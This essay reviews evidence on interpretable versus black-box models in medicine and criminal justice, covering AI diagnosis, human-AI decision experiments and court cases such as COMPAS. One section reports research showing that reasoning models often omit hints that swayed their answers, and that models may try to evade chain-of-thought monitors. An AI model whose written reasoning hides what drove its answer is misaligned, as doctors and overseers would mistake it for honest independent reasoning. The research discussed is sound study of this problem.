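Mirai's record is mixed. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk in Mexican women* reports a C-index, a measure similar to AUC, of 0.63 overall and only 0.55 for images from one manufacturer's machines. Even so, hospital researchers chose this black box in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*. They used it to identify patients in the top tenth of risk, after setting the threshold on 114,229 of their own mammograms. Radiologists did not use the scores to interpret the images, so ranking patients well mattered more than explaining their scores.

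### Diagnosis from written cases

Rudin acknowledged that some high-stakes applications might require a complete black box, but wrote that she had not yet encountered one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Applications that use large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, are now serious candidates.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system directs a language model to act as a panel of clinical experts. The system selects questions about the patient's history and identifies what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, revises its list of possible diagnoses based on the results, and orders more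 tests if necessary.

The researchers tested it on simulated patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians worked alone, although doctors would usually consult specialists about such puzzling patients. This limitation matters less for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 percentage points. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a different study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

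The closest readable rival to MAI-DxO is INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program more than forty years old. It gave each disease points for the findings it would explain and took points away for expected findings that were absent. In a 1982 report, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers tested it on 19 cases from the same journal, with 43 diagnoses to find. The program found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35. The two programs were tested on different cases, so their results can't be compared directly, but INTERNIST-1 did worse than the doctors of its day, while MAI-DxO did much better than the doctors it was compared with.

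Diagnosis is harder for a readable model than risk scoring because there are so many possible answers. A seizure score predicts one risk from six findings, while a general diagnosis system has to choose among thousands of diseases and decide which findings to look for. A concept bottleneck needs a fixed list of findings before training. The prediction might stay readable if a language model only found the six facts in a patient's notes, a doctor checked them, and a point score calculated the risk. This would work only for questions that already have a score.

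Rudin's proposed rule would allow a hospital to use MAI-DxO, since no known interpretable model performs equally well. Her remark that she had met no application needing a black box is harder to defend as a general guide. Whether medicine needs MAI-DxO depends on patient outcomes, which can't be learned from simulated cases. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians.

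### Is the written reasoning the real reason?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. If that text were the actual calculation, MAI-DxO would be a readable model. Researchers call how well the text reflects what produced the answer its faithfulness, similar to fidelity for other explanations.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations faithfully report what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In medicine, the hint might be a guess in a referral letter. The model could adopt the guess but justify it entirely from the blood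 tests, and the doctor would mistake this for an independent second opinion.

For another test of faithfulness, reported in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then swapped the two and asked again. They looked for cases where a model argued for "yes" both times. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. That model did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other, so no single percentage can settle how far to trust its reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their rates may differ.

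Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of the real calculation. A long diagnosis with several rounds of tests probably meets that condition in part. The model may need to write down the test results to keep track of them, but still leave out whatever first made it suspect a disease.

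Examining the model's internal activity could fill such gaps, but researchers can so far trace only parts of it and can't fully explain how a large model reaches a diagnosis.

A doctor can benefit from written reasoning even if it isn't faithful. If the text says that a low sodium level points to a failing adrenal gland, she can check the sodium level, judge the argument and order a test to confirm the disease or rule it out. Rudin and her co-authors themselves think interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or correct the output afterwards. A judge has no such test for a prediction that a defendant will be rearrested. Even in medicine, the check works better for a diagnosis the system proposes than for one it never mentions.

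## Controlled experiments: do people decide better when they can see the reasons?

A doctor who can see a model's reasons may not check them, or may check them badly. Researchers measure the effect of showing reasons by giving people the same predictions with and without them and comparing their decisions. So far, people who see how a model works have rarely been better at catching its mistakes, although written step-by-step reasons have helped in a few experiments.

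Most of this research tests post hoc explanations of black boxes, so it provides only indirect evidence about interpretable models. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which clinicians and other users evaluated medical AI systems that provide explanations. More than 80% of the studies used post hoc methods such as SHAP and heat maps, and only two concerned interpretable models. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.

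### Apartment prices with two variables or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest test of readable models, four online experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Most participants had a linear regression to help them, which used either two variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every group for almost every apartment, so differences in people's estimates came from how the screen presented the model.

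In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate, while another 252 made their estimates without a model. Those who saw the two-variable formula guessed the model's predictions best, so they had understood it. But their own estimates followed the model no more closely than those of people with the eight-variable black box. Everyone would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model's prediction.

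The researchers then tested whether people would catch a bad prediction, using a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, however few bedrooms there are, so its prediction was far too high. Anyone who could see the weight for bathrooms could have worked this out. Yet people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers found the same result with about 600 new participants after dividing the prices by ten to bring them near the American median.

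Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, about 800 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with another 800, the harm returned, except among people who also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. An agency could likewise ask caseworkers for their own judgement first and flag unusual cases. Kelly proposes that a medical model should flag any patient who is unlike its training data, and it could do so whether or not anyone can read the model.

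People who saw all eight weights were the least able to guess the model's output and the least accurate in their own estimates. Sparsity therefore made the model easier to follow, but it didn't help people catch the mistake.

The weights did help the researchers, who designed the trap after seeing from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Reading the models also helped Rudin's team find faults when they worked on the New York power grid. People with time to examine a model may benefit more from a readable one than people who have to judge one case after another.

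### School staff and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) chose participants with some knowledge of the field, recruiting 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school staff saw models that predict which students will fail, so that a school can offer them tutoring. The property workers saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can inspect them.

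Each person saw one readable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one black box (with or without SHAP values). For each, they had to predict the model's output for one student or house and then say which fact was most important in the model.

On average, people did no better with the readable models on either task, and they rated these models as more confusing. They had particular trouble with the tree. When 76 property workers named what they thought was the most important fact in the tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the floor area above ground and 20 the grade of the house. With the linear formula, 71 out of 84 chose the grade. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the fact at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions listed how important each fact was.

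They admit that this second task was flawed because the screen showed a single student or house but the question was about the model as a whole, so some people named the fact that mattered most in that one case. The task was also unusually easy with a black box, because the screen shaded each fact by its overall importance and people could answer by finding the darkest row. A weakness of the first task was that each person made only one yes-or-no prediction per model and could get it right half the time by guessing.

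The study is therefore weak evidence that people understand black boxes equally well. It is better evidence that a tree or a formula isn't self-explanatory to someone who has never used one. The French trauma doctors' trouble with logistic regression suggested the same.

Bell and colleagues also found that the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best readable model 88%, for both students and houses. Schools and assessors can handle only a quarter of cases, so the researchers also measured precision among the quarter that each model ranked highest. For students, the two kinds of model tied at 77%. For houses, XGBoost reached 85% and the best readable model, a decision tree, reached 78%. If assessors inspected 5,400 houses, using the tree would mean about 380 more wasted visits.

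The true gap may be smaller. When two models flag the same number of houses, the one with more correct flags also finds proportionately more of the expensive houses. Yet XGBoost found 77% of them, only three points more than the 74% found by the best readable models. The black box shown to participants was a random forest, not XGBoost, and its precision for houses was 78%, the same as the tree's.

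### Two studies of interpretable models with clinicians

The two studies of interpretable models that Gambetti and colleagues found had different results. In one, physicians judged the risk of complications after surgery for eight to ten patients, using a program that estimated the risk and listed the three facts that contributed most to each estimate. Their sorting of patients by risk improved by a net 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. But the comparison was with physicians who had no program, so the improvement may have come from the estimates rather than the reasons. The program also combined additive models with random forests, so it was only partly readable.

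In the other study, clinicians who treat neurological disorders saw several kinds of explanation. They rated decision trees easiest to understand, but those who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse. As with physicians' stated preferences for a risk calculator, clinicians' liking for an explanation did not mean they decided better with it.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In a much larger trial of post hoc explanations, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

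For three patients, the clinicians also saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for another three, they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in points |
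|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

A close look at the explanations would have revealed the bias. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Rudin expected even a rough explanation to expose the network that relied on the word "portable" on X-rays. A developer reviewing hundreds of images might well notice such a pattern, but clinicians who saw one patient at a time mostly did not.

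The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from explanations. They reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have done nothing or prevented more than half of the harm. If the figures in the table are right, a model that showed only predictions would do as much harm as good if it were biased for one patient in five, compared with nearly one in three for a model that also showed explanations.

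### Explanations written by a language model

Heat maps leave the user to work out what the marked area means. A language model can write the explanation in plain English, but a fluent explanation may persuade people even when the prediction is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this on lay people and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

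In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier also gave a prediction for each photograph, and was right for ten and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the classifier's output.

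| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, they improved results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, written explanations would stop improving the overall result once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. The extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four formats were not.

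Average accuracy doesn't show which patients benefit. Across all formats, AI raised overall accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. The AI mostly spared people needless worry and did little to help them recognize cancer.

The language model wrote reasons for whatever the image classifier had predicted, including its wrong answers. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Mismatched halves are a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person had no easy way to tell that they were misleading here. Lay people followed correct predictions more often with a written explanation than with a heat map or similar photographs, even when dermatologists had rated the explanation as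 poor.

### Were the physicians really resistant?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph of a skin condition. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing a prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. These physicians did, but the difference between seeing the prediction alone and seeing it with an explanation was not statistically significant, so it gives hospitals little reason to remove explanations.

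Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are a weak test of it, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers for a wrong prediction to overturn. Lay people started at 69.7%, partly because they chose between only two answers, so their accuracy could drop much more.

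A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But the study classed people as deferential if they gave no correct answers in the cases where the AI was wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases. Someone who ignored the AI but had never heard of the disease would still count as deferential, so the measure may partly reflect what people knew. The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential people had been the least accurate before they saw any advice.

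Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians. Their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, which can help them decide when to ask a dermatologist. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. The researchers recommend asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first. The same step removed the harm in the apartment experiments.

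### Why other experiments with physicians disagree

The results for explanations were much better in a second experiment from 2026. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone, and three other groups received advice from GPT-4 in different forms. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

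However, asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses:

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) |

The radiologists gained most from the step-by-step advice, which was also right most often. It was correct for 80% of the 20 patients, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis, a difference of one case. If everyone with the step-by-step advice got that case right because of GPT-4, and everyone with the single diagnosis got it wrong, it would account for 5 of the 7.2 points. The real share is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have disregarded the advice. A cleaner experiment would have shown all the groups the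 same diagnoses, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with almost all their apartment prices.

Research on heat maps has found less benefit. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

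The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave lay people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing part of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

The same researchers then tested people on verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its written explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. Readers of the explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the other group. Each group had just 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

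Explanations may help most when the reader can verify them on the spot, though this is still a guess because the experiments also differed in the accuracy of the AI and the skill of the participants. A reader of a logic question has the whole problem on the page and can test each step of the argument against it. Radiologists can similarly check a GPT-4 explanation that describes masses in the liver on a scan. A primary care physician who doesn't know a skin disease can't check a description of it this way, and a coloured patch on an X-ray is hard for anyone to check.

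If the guess is right, short scoring systems have an advantage. For example, a doctor using the 2HELPS2B seizure score can compare each point with the patient's EEG and notes. None of these experiments with physicians tested such a score.

### When the evidence only looks convincing

People who can check a reason may still check it badly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

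The physicians' opinion of the passages predicted what they did next:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage cannot prove a wrong answer, so the physicians may have mistaken a passage about the right disease or drug for proof of the point in question. They might have been more suspicious if CORA had given no sources.

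The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad passages at random. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the passages generously. If so, removing the passages would change little. The study also had no group that saw answers without sources, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

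### Distrust after seeing a mistake

These experiments mostly found over-reliance, but complaints from doctors and judges usually express reluctance to use scores at all. Feedback may partly explain this difference. Chanda and colleagues never told the physicians whether CORA's advice was right, whereas a doctor at work sometimes finds out that a score was wrong.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do, and chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's.

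In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardized test. Only about a third chose to use a model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Having some control mattered more than how much they had, since almost as many people chose the model when the limit was two points.

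The remedy didn't depend on showing anyone how the model worked. An agency whose caseworkers ignore a score might therefore increase its use by letting them adjust it, which would be cheaper than building a new model. A tight limit on adjustments would also address Meehl's worry that experts make too many exceptions. A judge who can move a 50% risk only to 48% or 52% can't do much damage, but she also can't correct the estimate much when she knows a decisive fact that the model leaves out.

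People can trust a model both too little and too much within the same hour. Participants in the apartment experiments moved away from the model's good predictions, which made their estimates less accurate, and then stayed too close to its bad one. Telling them to trust the model more would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments but made the last one worse. They needed to know which predictions to doubt, and they could tell this better from the red warning than from the formula.

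### How far the results apply to real decisions

Most of these researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to what each group saw. Their results are enough to refute the idea that showing people a model's workings always improves their decisions, but not to predict what would happen in a hospital or a court.

The decisions in these studies had no real consequences. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, so participants earned nothing extra by being careful, and Bell and colleagues note that the teachers in their survey had no connection with a real student. The researchers also chose how often the AI would be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model for half the patients shown with predictions, and Cohen and colleagues had the AI fail on 40% of questions in their two larger experiments. A hospital's tool might fail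 much less often, and its users might become less watchful.

The tasks were also short. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, including learning about two unfamiliar models. A neurologist who uses the same six-item score every week has time to learn where it goes wrong. An experiment that ends after a dozen cases can't measure this learning, so it may understate how much readable models help regular users.

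The experiments also barely test Rudin's point that experts need to combine a score with facts it leaves out. People with the two-variable apartment model had six other facts about each apartment, but adding those facts to the model hardly improved its predictions, so people could gain almost nothing by considering them. Physicians in the skin experiments had only a photograph, without the patient's age or medical history. Jabbour's clinicians had symptoms and test results as well as an X-ray, but their model was a black box.

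A more direct test would show neurologists the 2HELPS2B risk percentage for a series of patients, and show half of the neurologists the points behind it as well. For some patients, the notes would show that the recorded seizure was actually a faint, and the researchers would count how many doctors in each group lowered their risk estimate. A similar test for judges could include a wrong number of prior arrests. None of the experiments described here included judges or child-welfare workers, so the evidence for those groups has to come from court cases and tools already in use.

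## Case reports and court rulings

Much of the argument for interpretable models rests on individual failures, some of which led to lawsuits. In most of these cases, a readable formula would have helped someone find or prove a mistake. But publishing the existing formula or testing the black box more thoroughly would often have been enough. European and American rules increasingly call for explanations, but none of the rules described below requires an interpretable model.

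### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that critics of black boxes often cite. The project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned if-then rules, and one rule revealed the asthma pattern that London discusses, in which patients with asthma were less likely to die because they had received intensive care. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied those patients the care that had lowered their risk.

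The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The project instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

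Readability therefore changed which model the project used, before any patient was harmed. But on the first set of patients, logistic regression put 900 more of every 10,000 pairs in the wrong order than the network did. Nobody knows whether the network's hidden faults would have caused more deaths than its better predictions prevented.

#### The 2015 model

Caruana and his co-authors later returned to the project's other dataset, on which the network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. It contained 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They trained a GAM, which has one curve per variable, and a second version that added ten terms for pairs of variables. They also tested both types of model on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables and training data from almost 200,000 patients.

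| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On these two tasks, the GAM with pairs matched or beat the black boxes. The table has no result for the old neural network, but the GAM with pairs probably came close to it too, since an AUC 0.02 higher than logistic regression's would be about 0.86. Much of the gain over logistic regression came from the GAM's curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands for the regression, and the GAM's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same bands.

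The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Suppose the graph subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds of death for patients with asthma. If a patient's predicted risk would otherwise be the average 11%, the graph lowers it to 8%. Deleting the graph returns the prediction to 11%, and redrawing it to add 0.3 raises the prediction to 14%. The data can't show which is right, because most of the asthma patients had received intensive treatment. The doctor has to use medical knowledge to decide.

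In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, although they had readable models too. People find a fault in a readable model only if they look at the right graph and recognize that it is strange. They can check all 56 graphs in the pneumonia model, but the hospital readmission model has more than 4,000, and nobody will study them all.

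Researchers could also have found the asthma problem in the black box by running each patient's data through it twice, once with asthma and once without, but only if they had already suspected asthma. The rule-learning program showed them a problem they hadn't thought to look for, which is the best evidence this case offers for readable models.

### The mark of the portable scanner

The X-ray network that Rudin cites, which relied on the word "portable", came to light without an interpretable model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained and tested networks for detecting pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and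 1.0% in Indiana. One network learned from Mount Sinai and NIH images together, and the researchers then tested it on new ones:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first figure is much higher than the others because the network could tell the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network that the researchers trained only to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals.

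The researchers confirmed the cause with an experiment. When they selected images so that 5% from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they changed the shares to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases, but this gap is too large to explain by chance. The researchers found the gap by testing a black box at another hospital, as supporters of validation recommend.

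A network's reliance on the word "portable" on an X-ray is harder to detect by testing it at another hospital. Technicians take portable machines to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the label is a sign of serious illness. Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* uses heat maps to show which parts of an X-ray raised or lowered the prediction. For one patient, the label and the edges of the image raised the predicted risk of pneumonia, while the part of the lung that looked infected lowered it. Hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, so Zech expects this shortcut to work at new hospitals too. A network could therefore pass a test at another hospital while giving doctors little information beyond the fact that the patient is confined to bed.

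Someone had to examine how the network reached its predictions, and a post hoc heat map was enough for that. The case supports inspecting models, but it is evidence against the claim that only interpretable ones can be inspected usefully. The evidence is also weaker than the case's fame suggests. Zech shows heat maps for only a few patients, and he couldn't measure how much the network depended on portable machines because the NIH records don't show which X-rays came from them.

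An interpretable network might have made the shortcut more obvious. If ProtoPNet had stored the word "portable" as a prototype, the image would have been hard to miss. A concept bottleneck might have hidden the shortcut, because its opaque first part could use the word to help detect fluid in the lungs. Researchers can also test for such shortcuts directly. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes a team that swapped the text between X-rays of people with and without COVID-19 and found that the models' performance depended on it. The team reports that network design made little difference, whereas better data made a large one.

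### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

Glenn Rodríguez was a prisoner in New York State with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler. He found a mistake in one entry on his form. But the company behind COMPAS keeps the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had changed his score or persuade anyone to correct it. He returned to the board in 2017 with the same score, argued for parole despite it, and went home in May.

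A public formula would have helped Rodríguez. With the five-line rearrest score described earlier, a prisoner could show by hand how one wrong point changed his score. Rodríguez didn't need a different model, though, because the owner of COMPAS could have published the existing formula. Even with the formula secret, the prison could have corrected the entry and run the software again. A lower score also might not have freed him in 2016, because parole boards consider other things. Wexler says only that he "might have gone home much earlier".

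#### How many forms contain a mistake

Rudin uses his case to argue for models with few inputs. The earlier figure, that 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, assumes that each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong and that one wrong entry doesn't make another more likely. The chance that every entry is right is then 0.99^130, or about 27%.

Real mistakes may not be independent. A hurried interviewer, or one who has opened the wrong person's file, will make several on the same form. Suppose that one form in ten is careless, with 10% of its entries wrong, and the rest are perfect. The average error rate is still 1%, but far fewer forms are affected:

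| Entries on the form | Forms with a mistake, if independent | Forms with a mistake, if one form in ten is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 10% |
| 26 | 23% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |

Short forms are less likely to contain a mistake either way, but the longest form is less than four times as likely as the shortest to contain one in the last column, compared with about 24 times in the previous column. The 1% is also an assumption.

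The COMPAS score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 entries, so the second row is more relevant to it. Not every mistake changes a prediction, but when a model has fewer inputs, each one tends to affect the prediction more. In the three-rule CORELS list, typing four prior offences instead of three for a 35-year-old changes the prediction from no arrest to arrest. In a long weighted sum, the same error might not change the person's risk group. The stronger argument for a short form is that prisoners can check it themselves.

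### Sentencing, disability budgets and welfare fraud

Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS in sentencing him. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high risk scores when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret calculation, and that it was wrong to take his sex into account.

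In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of a software-generated risk score at his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the answers on his form and the public record of his offences, even though he couldn't check how the software combined them. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required presentence reports containing a score to include a warning that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

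A readable formula would have improved Loomis's hearing, though it probably wouldn't have shortened his sentence, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The two sides disagreed about whether the software counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and anyone with the formula could have settled that in minutes. The warnings are a poor substitute, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is wrong for the defendant.

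Idaho used a formula to set the yearly care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and some of their budgets fell sharply without explanation. Officials at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court made them disclose it, which let the plaintiffs' experts find serious faults in the data and statistics behind it. The judge ruled in 2016 that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, and the state later agreed to replace it.

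The Idaho formula was a regression in a spreadsheet, which is close to what Rudin recommends. It was still flawed, and its simplicity helped no one while it was secret. Once the experts had the formula, they could find its faults and explain them to a judge, which would have been harder with a neural network. They also needed the past records, because the weights alone couldn't show whether the data used to fit the formula were any good.

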